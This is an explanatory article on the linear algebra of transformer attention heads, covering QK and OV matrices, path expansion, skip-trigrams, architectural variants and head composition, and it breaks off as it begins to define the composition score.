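# The mathematics of transformer attention heads and induction copying circuits

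## What a transformer computes, and the matrix facts needed to read it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models are transformers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Most of what a head does is matrix multiplication, so a researcher can work out much about it from its weights (the numbers set during training) without running the model. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

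Language models often repeat material from their context, the text they have received so far. After A B C A B, where each letter stands for a word, a model will tend to predict C. There are at least two possible reasons. Suppose a text mentions Barack Obama and, a page later, reaches "Barack" again. The model may predict "Obama" because an attention head copied the name from the earlier page, or because "Obama" follows "Barack" very often in the training data, in which case the earlier page made no difference. The output is the same in both cases, so can the model's weights show that it copied, and how?

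### From text to prediction

A tokenizer, a program outside the network, first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The full list of possible tokens is the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set most of the notation in this area, analyzes small models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can become different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it. " Ralph" with a space in front may be one token, while "Ralph" without the space becomes two, "R" and "alph". A model that repeats a name at the start of a paragraph may therefore produce different tokens from the ones it received.

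The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for every token in the vocabulary, and embedding a token means taking its column, a list of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers (typically 768 in Elhage and colleagues' models). That column is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. In a standard model the layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then an MLP layer. If $x$ is the stream before such a pair, the update, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is

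$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix and "writes" to it only by adding a vector, so the final stream is the embedding plus everything the layers added.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. It works on each position separately, so it can transform information but cannot move it between positions. Because $\sigma$ comes between them, $W_1$ and $W_2$ cannot be multiplied into one matrix, which makes MLPs much harder than attention heads to read from their weights. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their toy models and called their lack of progress on them a major weakness of the work.

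After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row per token, turns the stream vector into logits. A logit is the model's raw score for a candidate next token, before conversion to a probability. The softmax function does the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}.$$

With three candidates and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities. This matters for any test of copying, because a head that raises one token's logit makes that token more likely only if it raises the others by less.

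In a transformer with no layers, the logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, and the model can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token. The same product is one term in the logits of every larger transformer, so a larger model can predict "Obama" after "Barack" through this term without using any attention head.

### What one attention head does

An attention head reads from source positions and writes to a destination position. In the language models discussed here, a source can only be the destination itself or an earlier position. The usual account describes the head's computation in three steps.

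1. **Queries and keys set the weights.** The head multiplies the stream at destination $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and the stream at each source $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product $q_i^\top k_j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to keep wide heads from producing huge scores, is the attention score for that pair. A softmax over the sources turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1.
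2. **The head averages the values.** It multiplies the stream at each source by $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and takes the weighted average $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. **The head projects the result back.** Queries, keys and values are short vectors, often of 64 numbers. Multiplying by $W_O$ gives $h_i = W_O r_i$, which is long enough to add to the stream.

The table of all the weights $A_{ij}$ is the attention pattern.

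Take the second B in A B C A B as the destination, and suppose the score for C's position is 5 while the other four scores are 0. The softmax gives C a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 0.97, so the head's output is almost entirely $W_O W_V$ applied to the residual stream vector at C's position. Producing such a score usually requires two heads in different layers, working as an induction circuit. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what it moves to the destination, so the four matrices reduce to two products, the QK matrix and the OV matrix.

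Apart from the ban on attending to later positions, nothing in these equations depends on word order, so models supply it separately. The models of Elhage and colleagues add a position-dependent vector just before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Other designs add one to the embedding, or rotate the queries and keys according to position.

### Why heads add up

An attention layer runs several heads side by side. The original description of the transformer stacks their result vectors into one long vector and multiplies it by one wide output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. They are not. If one cuts the wide matrix into blocks, one per head, then for two heads

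$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2.$$

The stacked form runs faster on hardware, but the summed form is the same computation and lets a researcher study one head by itself. Because unembedding is also linear, the logits can be written as a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write them as one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP.

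A head's own term includes only its direct effect, though. A head in the first layer also changes the stream that the second layer reads, and that indirect effect is included in other components' terms. Terms can also cancel. If one head adds 2 to C's logit and another subtracts 2, the logit doesn't change.

Layer normalisation complicates the sum further. Each time a layer reads the stream, most models first subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and offset. The vectors (3, 1) and (30, 10) both become (1, −1) before the learned part, so the overall size of the stream is lost. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the next layer's weights and biases. The divisor changes with the input, so Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a variable reweighting of the terms, and concede that terms passing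 through different layers are then not easy to compare. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. Barez and colleagues list other departures from the textbook design, such as the grouped-query attention of Llama 3, in which several heads share keys and values. The layers of these models still add their outputs to a common stream.

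### The matrix facts

Every matrix so far has acted as a linear map, taking one vector to another. The four examples below illustrate what the standard summaries of such a map measure. They use a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog". In each matrix $M$, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the amount by which attending to source token $b$ raises the logit of token $a$.

| Rows of $M$ | Effect | Eigenvalues | Trace | Singular values | Rank | Frobenius norm |
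|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 1) | each token raises itself | 2, 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −1) | each token lowers itself | −1, −1 | −2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | each token raises the other | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1), (0, 0) | "dog" raises "cat", "cat" does nothing | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. In the self-raising matrix, "cat" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The swapping matrix leaves cat + dog unchanged (eigenvalue 1) and reverses the sign of cat − dog (eigenvalue −1). Eigenvalues can also be complex. If each of three tokens raises the next one in a ring, the eigenvalues are 1 and $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$.

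The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, here the total of every token's effect on itself. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, a standard result that Kolter (2020) lists in *Linear Algebra Review and Reference*. The matrix for the ring of three tokens has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero.

Singular values capture effects that eigenvalues can miss. In *Singular Value Decomposition*, Boyd and Lall break the action of any matrix into three steps: measure the input along certain input directions, scale each measurement, and rebuild the result along certain output directions. The scaling factors, which are never negative, are the singular values. The output directions may differ from the input directions, whereas a matrix maps each of its eigenvectors to a multiple of itself. The one-way matrix in the bottom row, which maps "dog" to "cat", has a singular value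 of 1 but no nonzero eigenvalue, so a score based only on eigenvalues would miss it.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on, which equals its number of nonzero singular values. (Kolter equates rank with the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is right for symmetric matrices but wrong for the one-way matrix, which has rank 1.) The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and this severely limits attention heads. A head's output passes through a vector of perhaps 64 numbers, so the table of its effect on the logits has rank at most 64, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives that table 2.5 billion entries.

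The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the squared singular values have the same sum. Chen, in *Matrix norm and low-rank approximation*, uses the matrix with rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its squared entries add up to 4, as do the squares of its singular values, $\sqrt{3}$ and 1, so the norm is 2.

When $AB$ and $BA$ are both square, they have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues use this to compute the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix from a 64-by-64 one. The Frobenius norm, however, can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if $A$ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and $B$ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then $AB$ is all zeros, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1.

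A matrix can also act as a bilinear form, which takes two vectors and gives a single number, $x^\top M y$. Attention scores have this form, with a destination vector and a source vector as the inputs. The swapping matrix, which turns "cat" into "dog" when used as a map, gives 1 for the pair (cat, dog) and 0 for (cat, cat) when used as a bilinear form, so it scores mismatched pairs higher. Eigenvectors compare a map's output with its input, and a bilinear form has no output vector to compare, so using eigenvalues to interpret a scoring matrix requires a separate justification.

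### Ablation and null baselines

A weight matrix can show what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but not whether the model depends on that head. The usual way to check is ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and seeing what changes. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the share of performance that remains after ablation. If a model completes 80% of repeated sequences, and 20% after someone ablates a head, the score is 0.75. They recommend taking the same measurement on random components of matched size, which is sensible because removing almost anything from a network may do some harm. A small drop is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to cases in which redundant pathways compensate for the missing component, so that a component the model normally relies on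 appears not to matter.

A score also needs a null baseline, the value it would take without any learned mechanism. For matrix scores, this is the value for random matrices of the same shape or spectrum (eigenvalues or singular values). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with randomised networks, but only as a first step, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. In a larger comparison on the Pythia family of models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish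 Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores of feature interpretability were broadly similar for trained and randomised networks.

Elhage and colleagues expect a random matrix to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, and their untrained heads fit this pattern. A head with almost entirely positive eigenvalues is therefore unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. But comparing a head with random weights only tests whether training made a difference. Showing that the head is unusual among trained heads requires comparing it with other trained heads.

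## One attention head as two matrices

Tests like these require a definite matrix for each head, but the three-step account uses four matrices plus a set of queries, keys and values. The queries, keys and values are intermediate results that never reach the residual stream, and multiplying the steps together eliminates them.

### Multiplying out the steps

Start with the output. Putting the formula for the values into the weighted average, and the average into the last step, gives

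$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

$W_O$ can move inside the sum because multiplying by a matrix distributes over addition. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ maps what the head reads at a source directly to what it writes at the destination. The attention scores collapse in the same way:

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j ,$$

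so the only matrix that matters for them is $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Elhage and colleagues write the whole head in two expressions:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x).$$

Here $x$ is the matrix of residual stream vectors, one per position, and $W_Q$ includes the factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The softmax runs separately for each destination position and excludes later positions.

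The symbol $\otimes$ denotes a tensor product. The table $x$ holds a vector for each position. $A \otimes W_{OV}$ mixes the vectors across positions using the weights in $A$ and applies $W_{OV}$ to the vector at each position, in either order. Suppose two positions hold the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), $W_{OV}$ swaps the two coordinates, and the second position puts a weight of 0.25 on the first position and 0.75 on itself. Mixing first gives (0.25, 0.75) at the second position, which swapping turns into (0.75, 0.25). Swapping first and then mixing gives the same result.

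The two-matrix description needs few changes when a model adds biases (constant vectors) to its queries, keys and values, as many models do. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) works through them. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a value bias adds the same vector at every position, whatever the text. A key bias shifts all of a destination's scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. A query bias does change the attention weights, by adding a term that raises the scores of certain sources for every destination.

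The two-matrix form is for analysis. Elhage and colleagues write that running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient". For example, if each stream vector has 768 numbers and each head uses 64, $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries, while $W_O$ and $W_V$ together have 98,304.

### What is linear

A head's output is linear in its input when the attention weights $A$ are held fixed, but the full head is not linear because $A$ also depends on the input. Doubling every stream vector quadruples every attention score. If the scores for two sources are 1 and 0, they become 4 and 0, and the weights change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.98 and 0.02.

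Elhage and colleagues turn this into a procedure that runs the model once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, however many layers there are.

Freezing the attention patterns shows what each head moved, but not why it attended where it did, which is sometimes what needs explaining. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends on a second "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Their earlier method, which froze the patterns, found a strong direct connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction. This amounts to saying that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally",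 which they reject as an explanation. Their newer method analyses the attention scores before the softmax. These scores are bilinear, so writing each residual stream vector as a sum of features (directions that stand for recognisable properties) splits the score into one term for each pair of features.

### One layer as a sum of paths

Let $t$ hold a one-hot vector for every position, with a 1 for the token there and zeros elsewhere, so that $W_E t$ picks out the embeddings. A one-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, adds the output of every head, and unembeds:

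$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

$\text{Id}$ is the identity, which leaves things as they are. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum in which every term is one route from a token to the logits:

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E).$$

This is called path expansion, and it gives a one-layer model with 12 heads 13 terms, one for each head plus $W_U W_E$. The term $W_U W_E$ is the zero-layer model described earlier, and it contributes bigram statistics (how often one token directly follows another). In a one-layer model it doesn't have to match those statistics exactly, because the heads predict part of them.

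The attention pattern also becomes a function of the tokens:

$$A^h = \text{softmax}(t^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\, t).$$

Each head of a one-layer model reduces to two tables whose rows and columns are tokens. In the expanded QK matrix, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, the rows are destination tokens, the columns are source tokens, and each entry is an attention score. In the expanded OV matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, the columns are again source tokens, and the rows are the tokens whose logits change.

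Each table has 2.5 billion entries and a rank of at most 64, and all four of the head's weight matrices together hold only 196,608 numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, because every step of the computation is understood but there is far too much of it for anyone to hold in mind.

The expanded QK matrix also leaves out position. If a model adds a position vector $p_i$ just before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the score is

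$$(x_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK} (x_j + p_j),$$

which multiplies out into four terms, and the expanded QK matrix covers only the one between two tokens. The term between two position vectors lets a head attend to the previous position regardless of the tokens involved. Elhage and colleagues found a small number of mainly positional heads in their one-layer models.

Dong and colleagues had published the same expansion earlier in 2021, for any number of layers. They wrote the output as a sum over paths, each with a product of attention patterns on one side and a product of weight matrices on the other. They used the expansion to prove that attention layers with no residual stream or MLPs make the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector, at a rate doubly exponential in depth. Adding the residual stream lets a path bypass a layer, and they suggest that these short paths prevent the convergence.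 Elhage and colleagues credit this work and do not present the mathematics as new, but they contributed its use for interpreting trained models.

### Skip-trigrams

Together, the two tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram, a source token is followed, after any amount of text, by a destination token and then the predicted token. In "keep … in mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in" and the output is "mind". The head's contribution is the attention from "in" to "keep", multiplied by the entry for "keep" and "mind" in the expanded OV matrix.

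Some large entries in these matrices are hard to understand without outside knowledge. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one model makes "nes" more likely, which continues the spelling of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Many other large entries correspond to repeating the source token, and most heads in these models mainly copy.

The factored form also predicts a particular kind of mistake. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Let "in" and "at" each attend to "keep" with weight 0.5, and let attending to "keep" have an output weight of 4 for both "mind" and "bay".

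| Text | Attention to "keep" | Output weight | Logits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in mind | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| keep … at bay | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| keep … in bay | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| keep … at mind | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

All four gain 2 logits, including the two wrong ones. The OV matrix has the same effect at "in" as at "at", because the destination isn't one of its inputs. Two extra logits multiply a token's odds against any unaffected token by about 7.4, but they don't change the odds between "mind" and "bay". Other terms have to separate those two. The bigram term can lower "bay" after "in", but it will do so after every "in", whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head could also correct the error.

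Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the expanded weights of their models, although they describe their printed examples as slightly cherry-picked. They did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy. Still, the trained weights contain a specific, odd-looking failure that the algebra predicts, which is a good sign for the method.

### Why only the products matter

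$W_Q$ and $W_K$ have no fixed meaning separately. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, writes out the freedom involved. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, replace $W_K$ with $M W_K$, and replace $W_Q$ with $M^{-\top} W_Q$. Then

$$(M^{-\top} W_Q)^\top M W_K = W_Q^\top M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ changes every query and key but leaves every attention score the same, because the two factors cancel in the product $W_Q^T W_K$. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ unchanged.

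$M$ has 4,096 free entries, so each trained head has a huge family of equivalent heads with different weights and identical behaviour. If a researcher notices that the seventeenth number in a head's keys is high for names, equivalent heads may not share that property. The size of $W_K$ also varies within the family, while $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ stay the same.

Ignoring normalisation, one can also rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation changes the entries of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, so single entries of those matrices mean little. It doesn't change their eigenvalues or singular values, or any entry of the expanded matrices, because the rows and columns of the expanded matrices correspond to tokens.

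### Objections

**Softmax couples all the sources.** Attention weights sum to 1, so more attention to one source means less for the others, and a skip-trigram's effect depends on more than its own three tokens. This can matter a lot, for example in a text that starts with "red" or "blue", then has "cat" or "dog", then a colon. The right continuation is "yes" after "red cat" and "blue dog", and "no" after "red dog" and "blue cat".

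Suppose every earlier token adds a fixed amount to the logit of "yes" minus that of "no". The amounts for red and cat must then have a positive sum, as must those for blue and dog, while red and dog, and blue and cat, must have negative sums. This is impossible, because the two positive sums and the two negative sums add up to the same total. (A constant contribution from the colon doesn't help, since it enters all four sums equally.)

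Yet one layer with two heads can solve the task. One head gives "blue" a very high score and writes nothing when it attends there. It therefore reads the animal only in texts that start with "red", where it can raise "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "dog". The other head gives "red" a very high score and writes nothing there, so it reads the animal only in texts that start with "blue", where it can raise "no" for "cat" and "yes" for "dog".

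So a one-layer model is not literally a sum of skip-trigrams, although Elhage and colleagues describe it as an ensemble of them and mention only in passing that the softmax depends on all the sources. The two matrices still describe both heads completely, because computing all the scores and then the softmax gives the exact behaviour. The mistake is to interpret one entry in isolation. A large QK entry leads to attention only if nothing else in the text has a larger one, so it matters which tokens tend to occur together, and the weights don't contain that information. Kamath and colleagues have the same difficulty in a much larger model. Their method explains each score, but working out why a head did not attend elsewhere still takes manual inspection.

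Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. This is harmless in the first attention layer if the stream there contains only the embeddings, because one can normalise each column of $W_E$ in advance. In later layers, the divisor depends on everything written to the stream so far.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI. They computed each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the divisor frozen. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, let the divisor adjust, and measured the actual change in the logit. Over 1,000 sequences, the two values differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual change.

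That is a large error for anyone who wants to predict what removing a head will do. It matters less for the decomposition itself, because the frozen-divisor contributions still add up to the model's actual logits, apart from a constant. Baroni and colleagues also eliminated the error by replacing the divisors with constants, one at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 on filtered text, though the largest model did extremely badly on a few sequences of unfiltered text. The modified models are similar to the originals but not identical, so a result found in one still needs checking in the other.

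**MLP layers are not linear.** This is the most serious objection for large models. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues expect their approach to explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

Path expansion still works up to an MLP's nonlinearity. If $W_I$ is the MLP's input matrix, then $W_I W_{OV} W_E$ gives how attending to each token affects each neuron's input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) goes further by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP with only a few features active at a time. For any given input, the OV matrices and transcoders then form a strictly linear graph. However, that graph holds only for that input, and each transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces.

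MLPs also limit what the expanded matrices can show. $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ describes a head that reads plain embeddings and writes straight to the logits. A head in the middle of a large model reads a residual stream that earlier layers have changed, and later layers process what it writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) therefore restates the two matrices in terms of features. The OV matrix of a copying head turns a feature for "X is here" into a feature for "say X". Embeddings roughly approximate the first kind of feature in very early layers, and unembeddings roughly approximate the second kind in very late ones, so the token tables work best in small models.

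Attention weights alone do not explain a head's output, which also depends on how the OV matrix maps each attended token. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token of a text and 0.1 on a name. If the OV matrix maps the first token to almost nothing and has an entry of 10 for the name, the head adds 1 to the name's logit, and the first token has almost no effect. Heads often attend to certain tokens by default when nothing else matches. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the source. Even this can mislead when an earlier head has written to the source position, because the information there may come from a different token.

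### What current architectures change

The equations so far describe a 2021 design. In the table below, $\Delta$ is the source position minus the destination position, $R(\Delta)$ is a rotation, and a superscript $g$ marks a matrix shared by a group of heads. All the forms omit normalisation.

| Design | QK matrix | OV matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $W_Q^\top W_K$ | $W_O W_V$ |
| Rotary positions | $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$ | $W_O W_V$ |
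| Rotary and grouped-query | $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K^g$ | $W_O W_V^g$ |
| Latent attention | $W_Q^\top W_{UK} W_D + W_{QR}^\top R(\Delta) W_{KR}$ | $W_O W_{UV} W_D$ |
| One vector as key and value | $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_{KV}$ | $W_O R(\Delta) W_{KV}$ |

Rotary position embedding, now in common use, rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The two rotations combine, so that only the distance is left:

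$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K\, x_j .$$

$R(\Delta)$ divides the head's 64 coordinates into 32 pairs and turns each pair at its own rate per position, so the head has a different QK matrix for every distance. For example, if a single pair turns by 60 degrees per position, and the query and key both equal (1, 0) before rotation, the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at distance one, −0.5 at distance two and −1 at distance three.

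Bento splits this family into a fixed part and a positional part:

$$W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K = W_Q^\top W_K + W_Q^\top (R(\Delta) - I) W_K ,$$

and compares their squared Frobenius norms. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the heads that were best at continuing repeated random sequences tended to have a relatively small positional part (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74). This makes $W_Q^\top W_K$ a more reasonable summary for those heads than for most. A ranking doesn't tell us how large the error is, however. Rotary positions also shrink the freedom to change coordinates. Only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair leave all the scores unchanged, which is 64 free numbers per head where there used to be 4,096.

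García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) point out in *RoVE* that rotary position embeddings don't rotate the values, so $A \otimes W_{OV}$ still holds and the OV matrix's output for a token is the same at any distance. They propose rotating the values too, which changes the OV matrix to $W_O R(\Delta) W_V$ and turns the single tensor product into a sum with one term for each distance $\Delta$.

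Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share keys and values. *DeepSeek* (2025), an overview of the Chinese company's models, also describes multi-query attention, in which all the heads share a single set. In both schemes, each head keeps its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so it still has its own two products and can be given any matrix test. But the heads in a group all read the same 64 or so directions at the source, so four of them passing a test for copying is weaker evidence than four unrelated heads passing it.

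Latent attention takes the sharing further by computing every head's keys and values from one compressed vector, $W_D x_j$, which each head expands in its own way (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). A separate, smaller set of queries and a shared key carry the rotary positions. In the equations, the content and position scores are added before the softmax, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this as computing two sets of attention weights and adding them. Separating position from content suits weight analysis well, because the part of the QK matrix that compares content no longer depends on distance.

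*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that departs much further from the original. One vector serves as both key and value for all the heads, so $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ share a factor, and whatever a head can match on at the source is also what it can move. Because that vector carries a rotation, the model has to apply a reverse rotation to each head's output, which makes part of the OV matrix depend on distance, as in García-Castellanos and colleagues' proposal. Several further changes affect the equations:

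- The model normalises queries and keys just before comparing them, so the scores are no longer exactly bilinear.
- It compresses runs of neighbouring tokens into single entries, so outside a window of recent tokens a source is no longer one token.
- An extra term in the softmax lets a head's weights sum to less than 1.
- Several parallel residual streams replace the single one, and matrices that depend on the input mix them between layers.

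*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares keys and values across layers. If we freeze all the input-dependent parts of such a model's attention, each head's output is still linear in what it reads. But more of the computation is now in the frozen parts, where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ do not describe it.

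## How one head uses the output of another

In a one-layer model, every head reads plain embeddings. A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to, so it can build on their results. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Without it, a two-layer attention-only model would be a one-layer model with more heads.

### Keys, queries and values

Let head 1 be in an earlier layer than head 2. At each position, the stream that head 2 reads splits into head 1's output and everything else:

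$$x_i = \bar{x}_i + W_{OV,1}\,u_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors that head 1 read. Head 2's attention score for destination $i$ and source $j$ then multiplies out into four terms, as Wang shows in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026):

$$x_i^\top W_{QK,2}\,x_j = \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK,2}\,\bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK,2}W_{OV,1}\,u_j + u_i^\top W_{OV,1}^\top W_{QK,2}\,\bar{x}_j + u_i^\top W_{OV,1}^\top W_{QK,2}W_{OV,1}\,u_j .$$

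The first term doesn't involve head 1. Head 1's output enters through the keys in the second term, through the queries in the third, and through both in the fourth. Wang proves that the fourth term's normalised size can't exceed that of either the second or the third, and therefore scores only those two. Head 2 can also read head 1's output through its values, which doesn't affect head 2's attention scores.

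| Type | Matrix product | What head 1 changes |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | $W_{QK,2}\,W_{OV,1}$ | what head 2 can match on at a source |
| Q-composition | $W_{QK,2}^\top\,W_{OV,1}$ | what head 2 looks for from a destination |
| V-composition | $W_{OV,2}\,W_{OV,1}$ | what head 2 moves |

Suppose head 1 is a previous-token head and the text is A B C A B. Head 1 writes information about the first B into C's position, and information about the second A into the last position. Through K-composition, head 2 can attend to a token that follows a B, which is how an induction circuit attends to C. Through Q-composition, head 2 could use the information about the second A to attend from the last position to an earlier A. Through V-composition, head 2 could attend to C's position and copy the information about B from there.

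### Virtual heads

K- and Q-composition change where head 2 looks, and their effect goes through a softmax. V-composition only chains one movement of information to another. With the attention patterns held fixed, the two heads simply multiply:

$$(\text{Id} + A_2 \otimes W_{OV,2})(\text{Id} + A_1 \otimes W_{OV,1}) = \text{Id} + A_1 \otimes W_{OV,1} + A_2 \otimes W_{OV,2} + A_2A_1 \otimes W_{OV,2}W_{OV,1} .$$

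The last term has the same form as an ordinary head, with attention pattern $A_2A_1$ and output matrix $W_{OV,2}W_{OV,1}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend only to the previous position, the virtual head attends two positions back. They often found heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide whatever is useful from that position.

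There are a lot of virtual heads. Two layers of 12 heads have 144 of them, and GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 9,504 made from two heads alone. Even if each one does very little, they could matter together. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model. They couldn't switch the virtual heads off directly, because a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation, so they ran the model several times:

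1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Every head now reads only embeddings, and the predictions come from $W_U W_E$ alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. The predictions now include every individual head but no virtual heads.
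4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. In a two-layer model this brings back the virtual heads, and with them the full model.

The virtual heads' contribution, measured by the drop in loss from step 3 to step 4, was small. The second-layer heads acting individually seemed more worth studying. Every run used the true attention patterns, which preserved all the K- and Q-composition, so the result isn't evidence against the importance of either. The result also comes from one small model, and Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter much more in larger ones.

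*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reports a similar result in a much smaller model, with two layers, one head per layer and a vocabulary of eight tokens. The model was trained to read three names, such as John, Mary, John, and predict the one that appears only once. The second-layer head used the first-layer head's output mainly to compute its queries and keys. A one-layer model with two heads also solved the task perfectly, so training can produce composition even when the task doesn't require it.

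### The composition score

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of the matrix product relative to the sizes of its factors:

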